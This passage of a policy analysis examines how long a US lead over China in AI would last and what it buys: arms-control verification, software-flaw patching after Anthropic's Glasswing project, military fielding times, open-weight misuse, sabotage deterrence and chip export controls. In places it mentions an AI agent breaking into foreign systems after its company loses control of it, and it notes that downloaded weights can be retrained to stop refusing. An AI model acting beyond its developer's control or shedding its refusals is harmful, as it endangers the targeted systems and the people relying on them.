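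Supporters of a long lead also want talks, but they expect better results from a position of strength. They argue that if both countries stopped today, China would stay six to seven months behind, which would be a poor deal for China if it expected to catch up next year but an attractive one if it expected to fall two years behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is now close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

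The opposing case is that the controls that create the lead also destroy the trust an agreement needs. At the first official talks in Geneva in 2024, Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls, according to four people who attended. Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally" view American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". Brundage and Werner warn that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, it might cut corners on safety or put its resources behind a single national champion.

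Some Chinese researchers have drawn similar conclusions about the American companies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a September 2026 blog post in which DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He added that slowing his work would achieve nothing because other companies would continue, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." Comments on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly supportive. These are the views of one researcher and his readers, not of the Chinese government, but they closely resemble the reasoning Thompson hears in the United States.

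Both sides of this dispute may be right, because they describe different effects. Falling further behind would give China more reason to want a pact, but the export controls that set it back would make it less confident that the United States would keep one. The record so far offers only limited evidence of which effect is larger.

Despite the failure in Geneva, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Their next agreements came at a summit in Washington in September 2026, when they set up what the White House calls the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and planned a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls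 US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

Bessent said in November that this work had begun. He expects the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The November 16 rule on renting chips abroad came between the two summits of that autumn. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI.

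So new controls did not prevent a narrow agreement. The administration still seems to have thought they might do harm, since Trump told reporters who asked how hard to press Beijing that "you [don't] want to insult China just before you get there." The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the meeting.

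None of these agreements requires either country to limit the capability of its models or delay building them. They cover things both governments already have reasons to want, such as human control over weapons and early warning of accidents. McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. An agreement to slow down would require each country to give up something valuable and trust that the other had done the same.

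### What verification would have to show

A country that secretly kept developing stronger models while the other stopped could take the lead. Each government would therefore need to know how many advanced chips the other has, where they are and whether they are being used to train new models or only to run existing ones. Brundage and Werner expect verification to rely on tracking the use of computing power. They suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways to measure each other's nuclear explosions.

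Verification need not find every hidden chip if the United States starts with a lead. Parrack's estimate that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute gives an idea of how much cheating it could tolerate. Suppose that both countries agree to stop for T months, but China secretly continues with a share f of its computing power. It then gains about T × √f months, and the United States, with a lead of L months, stays ahead as long as

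f < (L / T)²

For a pause of 12 months, the largest hidden share that would leave the United States in front is:

| US lead in months | Hidden share of China's compute |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3% |
| 6.5 | 29% |
| 12 or more | any |

If the US lead were two months, inspectors would have to notice if China were using one chip in 30 for secret work. With the present lead, they could miss a quarter of China's computing power and the United States would still be slightly ahead after a year. These figures are rough because the square-root rule may not hold for very small shares, and a country could also cheat by stealing research. Even so, a lead and an agreement can work together, since a longer lead makes an imperfect agreement safer for the country that is ahead.

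China would need much stricter checks, and it has reason to refuse the weak verification that the American advantage in compute lets Washington accept. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, so about 6% of American compute equals everything the Chinese labs use. If American companies hid that much, they could advance about as fast as the whole Chinese industry does now, from a position that is already ahead.

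Counting chips also isn't enough, because better training methods let a lab build a stronger model with the same hardware. Limits on computing power would therefore need regular revision. Amodei compares his proposed speed limit on self-improving AI to the Cold War treaties that limited nuclear missiles, and says such a limit is just on the edge of what is possible. Satellites could photograph missile silos, but an AI system rewriting training code inside a data center looks much like one doing ordinary work. Inspectors would probably need access to company records or to the machines themselves. Companies and governments would fear that this access could be used to steal their best methods.

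Even the planned incident channel needs rules the two countries have yet to agree on. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need technical staff to handle the reports and a common threshold for notifying each other. One likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites or other systems in the other country. To report it, a government would have to admit to a rival that a domestic company had lost control of its model.

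## What a lead changes for cyber, military and misuse risks

A lead in AI can protect a country even if nobody slows down, because whoever has a dangerous capability first can prepare for the day an opponent has it too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent treats the US lead as a defense in itself. How much a country can prepare in two months or in 18 depends on how fast people repair software, equip armed forces and get ready for misuse, all of which usually take longer than releasing a new model.

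### Finding and repairing software flaws

Attackers often break into computers through flaws in software. If the software's maker finds a flaw first, it can publish a patch, which protects users once they install it. An AI model that finds flaws for defenders can find the same flaws for attackers, so the country with the better model has a head start only until its rival builds an equal one.

Anthropic tried to use such a head start in 2026. It kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On April 7 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic sells security tools based on its models, so it benefits from reporting a high count.

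Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser shows how much a well-prepared team can do in a short time. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits the model with finding 271 of the 423, including 180 that Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla had already built a system that filters out most false alarms by requiring a model to demonstrate each suspected flaw with a working test. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla doesn't think it has found every flaw, but it notes that attackers usually have to combine several flaws, even serious ones, to take over the browser.

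Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have been much slower. Anthropic scans their code itself and publishes running totals. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the number of reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
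| Flaws reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The projects patched 532 flaws in a little over five months, or about 100 a month. At that pace, a two-month lead would give them time to patch 4% of the 4,458 reported flaws still open in November, and an 18-month lead would give them time to patch 40%. Patching all of them would take almost four years.

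The speed of repairs depends on how fast people can work. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a report and design a repair, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In June the security company VulnCheck estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through the findings it had not yet reported. At the pace between May and November, it would need more than four years, because the models kept finding suspected flaws faster than people could check them.

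More staff could therefore help as much as more time. Anthropic reported in May that companies using a publicly available Claude model on their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. If open-source projects tripled their pace to 300 patches a month, they could fix November's reported flaws in 15 months, within an 18-month lead. In two months, they would still fix only about an eighth of them. Anthropic has said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

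Independent critics doubt some of Anthropic's figures. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck looked at flaws that both Claude and the projects' maintainers had assessed, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Garrity also found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger when its dashboard showed 421. So there are probably fewer unfixed serious flaws than Anthropic's totals indicate, and the number of repairs is uncertain.

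The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers with other models can already find many of the same flaws, and defenders have less time than one would expect from the lead. But building a working attack from a flaw is harder than finding the flaw, and the best American models were far ahead at building attacks in the British and American tests of Kimi K3.

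**Installing the patches.** A patch protects only the organizations that install it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws that the US government lists as already exploited by attackers, which organizations have the most reason to fix. The median time to fix one fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38%. The data cover more than 13,000 organizations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, and were collected before Mythos existed.

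Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Allowing another 43 days to install the patch brings the total to 57 days. A two-month lead would leave about four days to find, confirm and report the flaw, while an 18-month lead would leave 16 months. Even then, many organizations would be unprotected, because about three-quarters of the flaws in Verizon's data were not fully fixed during the year.

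Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. They don't need a frontier model to do this. A wave of patches therefore makes users who update quickly safer, but it can make those who update slowly less safe, at least for a while.

A lead in AI doesn't give defenders a period free of attacks, because some attackers exploit flaws before a patch is released. Google's security researchers found that the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the average at minus seven days, which means the first known attack now comes a week before the patch. These averages cover only the small minority of flaws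 that attackers actually used.

A two-month lead mainly helps products like Firefox, which have a large paid staff and automatic updates. An 18-month lead could also cover much of the open-source software that other programs depend on, if someone paid for the work. Neither would do much for a hospital or factory that rarely updates its machines. The actual head start from Mythos may fall between two and 18 months. In June a co-founder of Z.ai predicted that China would have a model on par with Mythos by the end of the year, less than nine months after Glasswing began.

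### How quickly armed forces can use a better model

A better model gives an army no advantage until its soldiers or weapons can use it. Anthropic argues that when a model gains a new ability in areas such as autonomous targeting or controlling drone swarms, a government can field that ability "in weeks, not years". Anthropic uses this claim to argue for a longer lead, so it is worth checking against the record.

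The US military has taken anywhere from weeks to more than a decade to put new technology into use. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a goal of making new commercial models available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon program that used AI to find objects in drone video, began in April 2017 and had software in use abroad within eight months. Both cases involve software that runs on equipment the military already had.

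New hardware takes much longer. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other systems within 18 to 24 months. Two years later it had delivered hundreds. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2025 that major weapons programs take almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable version.

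China's record is harder to see from outside. Anthropic says China's military is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks, but buying a model is only a first step toward relying on it in combat. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed Chinese-language military journals for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found Chinese defense experts worried about poor data, weak networks and sensors, and the difficulty of testing AI systems. They were writing before DeepSeek's best-known models came out, so some of these problems may have eased since.

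China has an advantage in putting AI into machines. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching artificial general intelligence than about spreading AI through industry and public services (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). He said they especially value robots and other physical uses, where China's manufacturing is strong. Chan said little about the military, but factories that make civilian drones and electronics can also supply an army.

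The lead that matters in a war is therefore

fielded lead = model lead + rival's fielding time − own fielding time

Suppose that, once each country has a capable enough model, China needs three months to field a new military capability and the United States needs nine. With a two-month US lead in models, American forces would get the capability four months after Chinese forces, but with an 18-month lead they would get it a year before them.

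Two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, disagree about this trade-off in its podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* (2026). Sebastian Mallaby thinks a model lead of three to six months may matter less than how quickly each country builds useful applications. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden administration, accepts this for small leads but says no difference in adoption could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. He is probably right about software, because few offices or command centers would take that long to switch to a much better model. But the two countries' production times for drones and missiles can easily differ by more than two years.

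Some weapons also can't use the best models. A small drone has to run a small model on its own chip, especially when the enemy jams its radio link, and a lead in large data-center models may not carry over to small ones. The lead should help most in cyber operations, intelligence analysis and planning, where the military can connect to a data center and needs little new equipment.

### What earlier weapons leads bought

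Leads of one to four years have occurred before in military technology:

| Technology | First country | Second country | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 34 |
| Fission bomb tested | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb tested | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 37 |
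| Intercontinental missile flown to long range | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 |

The US lead in fission bombs lasted more than three years, over twice as long as an 18-month lead in AI would. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945, and Japan surrendered within days, though historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender. After the war, the monopoly gave the United States less leverage than many Americans expected. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Soviet-backed communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that June.

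One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. It had nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to declassified government figures. The monopoly may still have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but there is no way to know whether Stalin would have ordered one. The failure of the Baruch Plan also counts against Anthropic's hope that talks with China will go best when the United States is far ahead. In 1946 the Soviet Union, as the weaker side, had good reason to refuse a deal that would have stopped it from catching up.

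The closest match to the lead Anthropic wants is the missile race, in which the Soviet Union lost its early advantage to greater American production. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile 15 months before the United States flew one to full range, but by 1961 the United States had ten times as many of these missiles.

Britain's battleship HMS Dreadnought had a different drawback. It made every older battleship obsolete, and Britain had more of those than any other country. Germany could then compete in a new class of ship in which Britain had only a small head start. Britain stayed ahead until the First World War by building more of the new ships than Germany did, at great expense.

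These leads also depended on definitions, as the AI lead does. The Soviet Union tested a simpler kind of thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, and if that counts as a hydrogen bomb, the American lead was nine months instead of 37.

AI may differ from all four cases because a strong model can speed up research on chips, weapons and its own successor, whereas a fission bomb can't help its owner design a better one. For this reason, Anthropic expects a lead in AI to widen into a lead across military technology. If that happens, an 18-month lead in AI could matter more than a four-year lead did in the 1940s. But the new designs would still have to go through testing and manufacturing, which were the slow steps in the earlier races.

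### When a follower publishes its weights

When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, criminals, terrorists and other governments get the same capability as the Chinese state. The owner of a closed model keeps some control over it. Mallaby cites a cyberattack in Mexico in which the attacker used Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI cut off access once they found out, which nobody could have done with a downloaded model.

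If the leader keeps its model closed and the follower publishes its own as soon as it catches up, the lead is the time everyone else has to prepare for misuse between the first private model with a dangerous skill and the first public one. That could be two months or 18 months, depending on the size of the lead. An American company could end that period early by publishing its weights, however far behind China was.

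Some preparations take longer than patching software. In 2020, almost 11 months passed between the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genome and the first authorization of a fully tested vaccine in the West. If a public model could help people make a new pathogen, a two-month warning would allow little more than emergency measures, such as stricter checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA. In 18 months a government could also stockpile protective equipment and improve its outbreak detection, though it would still not know which pathogen to make a vaccine against.

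DeepSeek's R1-0528, a 2025 model, complied with 94% of malicious requests in CAISI's test, and newer Chinese models have had similar problems. According to Anthropic, an independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far less often than American frontier models did.

Chinese labs also publish little about such risks. Anthropic reports that none of the 13 leading labs had disclosed an evaluation for these four kinds of weapons by 2025. Some may test without publishing, so they may be more careful than this record suggests.

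Better safeguards would help most with models that Chinese companies run on their own servers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train the model to stop refusing, so a perfect score on CAISI's test would not make an open-weight model safe. The decision whether to publish the weights matters more, and Beijing may increasingly make it.

The Chinese government has sent mixed signals about the release of AI models. Reuters reported on July 7, 2026, that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Later that month, in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping praised openness but also called for laws, monitoring and early warning to keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 without any visible government scrutiny.

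ChinaTalk's writers considered three things Beijing might do with a Chinese model as capable as Mythos: let the developer publish it as usual, give it first to ministries and trusted companies, or keep it secret for the state's own use. Three writers put the chance of ordinary publication at 20%, 35% and 45%, and a fourth thought a secret model was most likely. These are guesses by people who follow Chinese policy closely. Z.ai has since given its next model, GLM-5.3, to selected security partners first, which makes a staged release look somewhat more likely.

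If Beijing restricts its best models, criminals will get them later, and a longer US lead will matter less for this kind of misuse. The restriction would not protect the United States from the Chinese government, which could use the models to look for flaws in American software while Chinese companies fixed their own. If Chinese companies publish their best models as usual, the length of the US lead largely determines how long everyone has to prepare their defenses.

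### Whether a large lead invites attack

A long lead could also make the United States a target. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known version of this argument. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which had Pentagon contracts. Schmidt invests in AI and defense companies.

They argue that if one state came close to building AI far beyond human ability, it might use the system to disarm other states, or it might lose control of it. Other states could not accept either outcome, so they would try to stop the project. Those states could begin by spying on it, then secretly damage its training runs, then attack its power supplies and finally bomb its data centers. On this argument, no state should dare to seek dominance, because each knows that the others can do this.

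Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe it already describes the situation between the great powers. They advise the United States against a crash program to build superintelligence first. They want governments to make the threat of sabotage clearer and to build data centers away from cities, and they also favor keeping advanced chips and model weights from terrorists and hostile states.

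A simple calculation shows how the length of the lead enters the argument. Let d be the chance that the leader will achieve lasting dominance if nobody interferes, V the follower's loss if that happens, s the chance that an attack prevents it, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. The follower gains from attacking if

s × d × V > C

Suppose that V is 100, C is 20 and half of all attacks succeed. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of dominance is above 40%. If a two-month lead meant a 10% chance and an 18-month lead a 60% chance, only the longer lead would provoke an attack. C would be much lower for theft. If it were 2, theft would be worthwhile whenever the chance of dominance was above 4%, so the United States should expect attempts to steal its models with either lead.

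These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how the chance of dominance changes with the length of the lead. If AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, even a two-month lead might frighten a rival. The rival's fear depends on whether it still expects to catch up, which is harder to believe when the lead is long. One Chinese security analyst, quoted by Anthropic, wrote after the release of Mythos Preview that the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

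**Doubts about deterrence by sabotage.** Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, whereas sabotage would have to come before the dangerous system existed. There is no obvious moment to act, because each new model is somewhat better than the last and outside experts can disagree by several months about how far along each competitor is. A government could strike too late, or attack a project that was never close to dominance.

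Sabotage may also only delay a program. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran later installed many more. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons program. An AI developer can keep copies of its weights and code in many places, so destroying one data center would reduce its computing power but erase little of what it had learned.

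If the follower is only a few months behind, even partly successful sabotage might be enough for it to catch up. A three-month delay would erase a two-month lead but only a sixth of an 18-month lead. A longer lead gives the follower more reason to attack, but each success would gain it less, so it would have to attack repeatedly or on a larger scale. Larger attacks are easier to trace and more likely to lead to war.

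China also has less reason to panic than a state without nuclear weapons. It has hundreds of warheads, and an American lead in AI would not weaken their deterrent effect unless it helped the United States find China's missile launchers and submarines or disable its command systems. No one knows whether 18 months would be enough for that. Fielding would be a problem here too, because finding submarines takes sensors in the ocean as well as a good model.

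**Taiwan.** The chips behind the American lead come mostly from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A Chinese blockade or invasion could cut off the supply of new chips without an attack on American soil. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats this dependence as a serious weakness and urges the United States to make more advanced chips at home.

Export controls may make the weakness worse. Beijing has a reason to protect the factories as long as Chinese companies depend on them. The more successfully Washington keeps the best chips for its own side, the less China would lose, compared with the United States, if the factories stopped. If China expected to fall 18 months behind and stay there, it might see disrupting the factories as one of its few ways to close the gap.

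There are strong reasons to doubt that AI alone would lead China to start such a war, though it adds to the existing causes of conflict. China still buys large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan, and an invasion would risk war with the United States, heavy sanctions and military failure. It also wouldn't remove the chips already running in American data centers. The US advantage would shrink over several years as those chips aged, so an invasion would be a slow way to stop a rival that seems about to achieve dominance.

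The Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s by stealing designs and rushing its own program, not by attacking. Some Americans proposed a preventive war before the Soviet Union could build a bomb, but the government rejected the idea. This one case suggests that theft and a faster race are likelier responses to a long lead than a military strike. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the Soviet Union could expect to catch up eventually, while a country facing a rival with self-improving AI might not.

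The leading country can also try to make its lead less threatening. McGuire notes that the United States quietly cooperated with Moscow on permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Each side was safer if the other's weapons were harder to steal or misuse. Sharing methods for keeping AI systems under control could similarly make both sides safer, and the leader would give up little of its advantage.

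McGuire does not think such cooperation can replace a lead. He says the Biden administration considered managing AI jointly with China and judged it far riskier than a large American advantage, partly because Chinese officials see arms control as a trick that helped defeat the Soviet Union. That distrust makes it difficult to reassure China whatever the size of the lead, and a longer lead would require more reassurance.

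## Chip controls and the gap in computing power

US controls on finished AI chips limit Chinese companies' computing power as soon as sellers stop shipping, and the US government can lift them just as fast. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory, which China needs to make its own AI chips, work over years because a country needs years to build an advanced chip industry.

### How the thresholds work

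A seller needs a simple test of whether a chip requires a license. US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it calculates with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and TPP corrects for that by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it performs 1,979 trillion, which gives nearly the same result, 15,832. When the results differ, the highest is the chip's TPP.

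Since October 2023, any AI chip for data centers with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more has needed a license for China. Some slower chips also need one if they have high performance per square millimeter of silicon. Without that second test, a seller could split one fast chip into several slower ones and let the buyer connect them.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. Its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's, which made it poor for training, but it has more memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor. Bandwidth often matters more than calculating speed when a chip runs a finished model, so the H20 was still good for answering users. According to Forkast, the January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both conditions,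 while Nvidia's newer B300 meets neither.

| Chip | Speed × bits | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 × 4 | 54,000 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 × 16 | 12,032 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2,000 × 4 | 8,000 | 4.0 |

The B300 has almost seven times the TPP of the 950DT, which Huawei planned to start mass-producing in late 2026. The gap used to be smaller. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that the best Western chip was only about three times as fast as the best Chinese one on 16-bit numbers, down from ten times in 2018. Huawei's newest chip is slower than its last one, while Nvidia's have kept improving. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire expects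 a seventeenfold gap by the second half of 2027.

Specifications also overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C achieves about 60% of an H100's performance, although its total processing performance (TPP) rating is 76% as high. Huawei compares better when price is taken into account. If Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

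### From lithography machine to finished accelerator

Chinese factories can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares this to building up a detailed picture from several coarser stencils. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that the United States has also worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to restrict other chipmaking equipment.

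The method works, but each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch expects SMIC to stay at roughly this level, which the industry calls 5 to 7 nanometers, until at least the end of the decade.

Defects are the next problem. SMIC's reported yield, the share of its chips that work, was below 50% at 7 nanometers in mid-2025, compared with 90% at TSMC. If defects are spread evenly, yield falls exponentially with the area of the die, the single piece of silicon that holds the circuits:

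yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch, a process that yields 70% good phone chips of 137 square millimeters would yield only 12% good dies of 800 square millimeters. Huawei cut its dies from about 665 square millimeters in the 910C to about 400 in the 950, which would double the yield in Epoch's example from about 18% to 35%. McGuire suspects that the 950's lower speed is a sign of trouble in Chinese factories, and the gain in yield shows why Huawei might accept a slower chip to get more working ones.

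China has the most trouble with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies. The December 2024 controls cover any HBM that moves more than two gigabytes a second per square millimeter, which included every type then in production. Before the controls took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks, which Epoch expects to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on Chinese producers, mainly CXMT, which is only beginning to make HBM in volume.

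China is stronger at the last step, assembling processor and memory into one package. Its firms have done this work for foreign chipmakers for decades, and the export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding one die on top of another. Besi, the leading maker of one such tool, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter.

Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips and its next system will link 8,192, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. In Huawei's larger system, chips that are far apart share connections, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work close together. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from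 Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

### How much Huawei produces

Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It calculated the 2026 figure from the number of chips each source of memory could support. The last column of the table converts its estimates into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's speed with the H100's.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
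|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei's chips add up to about 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch's own total of 880,000. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei makes a little under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, though the upper end of Epoch's range is 6%. Only about a seventh of Huawei's total comes from chips with Chinese HBM. The split between chips is uncertain, especially the smuggled part, which Epoch calls highly speculative.

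Anthropic cites a December 2025 analysis by McGuire that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures come from his most generous scenario for Huawei, in which it makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. His middle scenario has half as many chips and puts Huawei's output at under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

McGuire worked on the chip controls and argues for keeping them, but Epoch reached a similar figure for 2026 with a different method. Neither comparison includes other chip companies in either country. McGuire's rough figures for 2025 suggest that including them would widen the gap. Google's AI chips would add about a third to the combined computing power of Nvidia's. If Cambricon, another Chinese designer, made 300,000 chips, they would add about an eighth to Huawei's total in his generous scenario and about a quarter in his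 middle one.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

In 2024, Chinese companies still got most of their chips legally from Nvidia. About a million Nvidia chips reached China that year, mostly versions with reduced performance, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a license for Nvidia's H20, which froze Chinese orders. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump personally, warning that the company would lose $5.5 billion. In July Nvidia announced that it would get the licenses.

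China then refused to let the H20 in. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a tactic to negotiate for better chips. That fits what happened next but is hard to prove. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that, after official H20 exports paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper.

On December 8, 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20. In return, sellers would pay the US government 25%, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. The January rule capped exports of each chip type at half its total US sales. CNAS (2026) calculated that China could therefore get almost 900,000 H200s or equivalents, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) put the limit at up to a million.

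At their maximum, these sales would have raised China's total processing power to over 250% above its projected 2026 baseline, according to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. CNAS found that the exports would be more than twice the expected output of Chinese factories. Epoch's later estimate of Huawei's production is higher, and by that estimate 900,000 H200s would roughly equal Huawei's entire 2026 output.

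But few H200s had reached China by mid-2026. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market* attributes the delay to conflicting American and Chinese requirements. The US rule set six conditions, including independent laboratory reviews, and licenses reportedly capped each customer at 75,000 chips. Meanwhile, Beijing was pushing its companies to buy Chinese hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Huang said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero.

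The January 2026 loosening of export controls added little to China's legal supply of chips in its first months, and Beijing was partly responsible. If China's government decided that it needed computing power now more than it needed to become independent of foreign chips, the same rule could let in hundreds of thousands of chips without Washington changing the thresholds again.

### Total computing power on each side

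Estimates of the American advantage in computing power range from three to one to almost 50 to one. Most of this range comes from counting different things:

| Source | What it counts | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips, projected for the end of 2025 | 3 times |
| Epoch AI | Computing power that ended up in each country since 2022 | about 7 times |
| Anthropic, citing another study | Computing power each side can use if controls are tightened | about 11 times |
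| ChinaTalk | Computing power of AI labs | about 16 times |
| IFP | Computing power made in 2026, with no exports to China or smuggling | 21–49 times |

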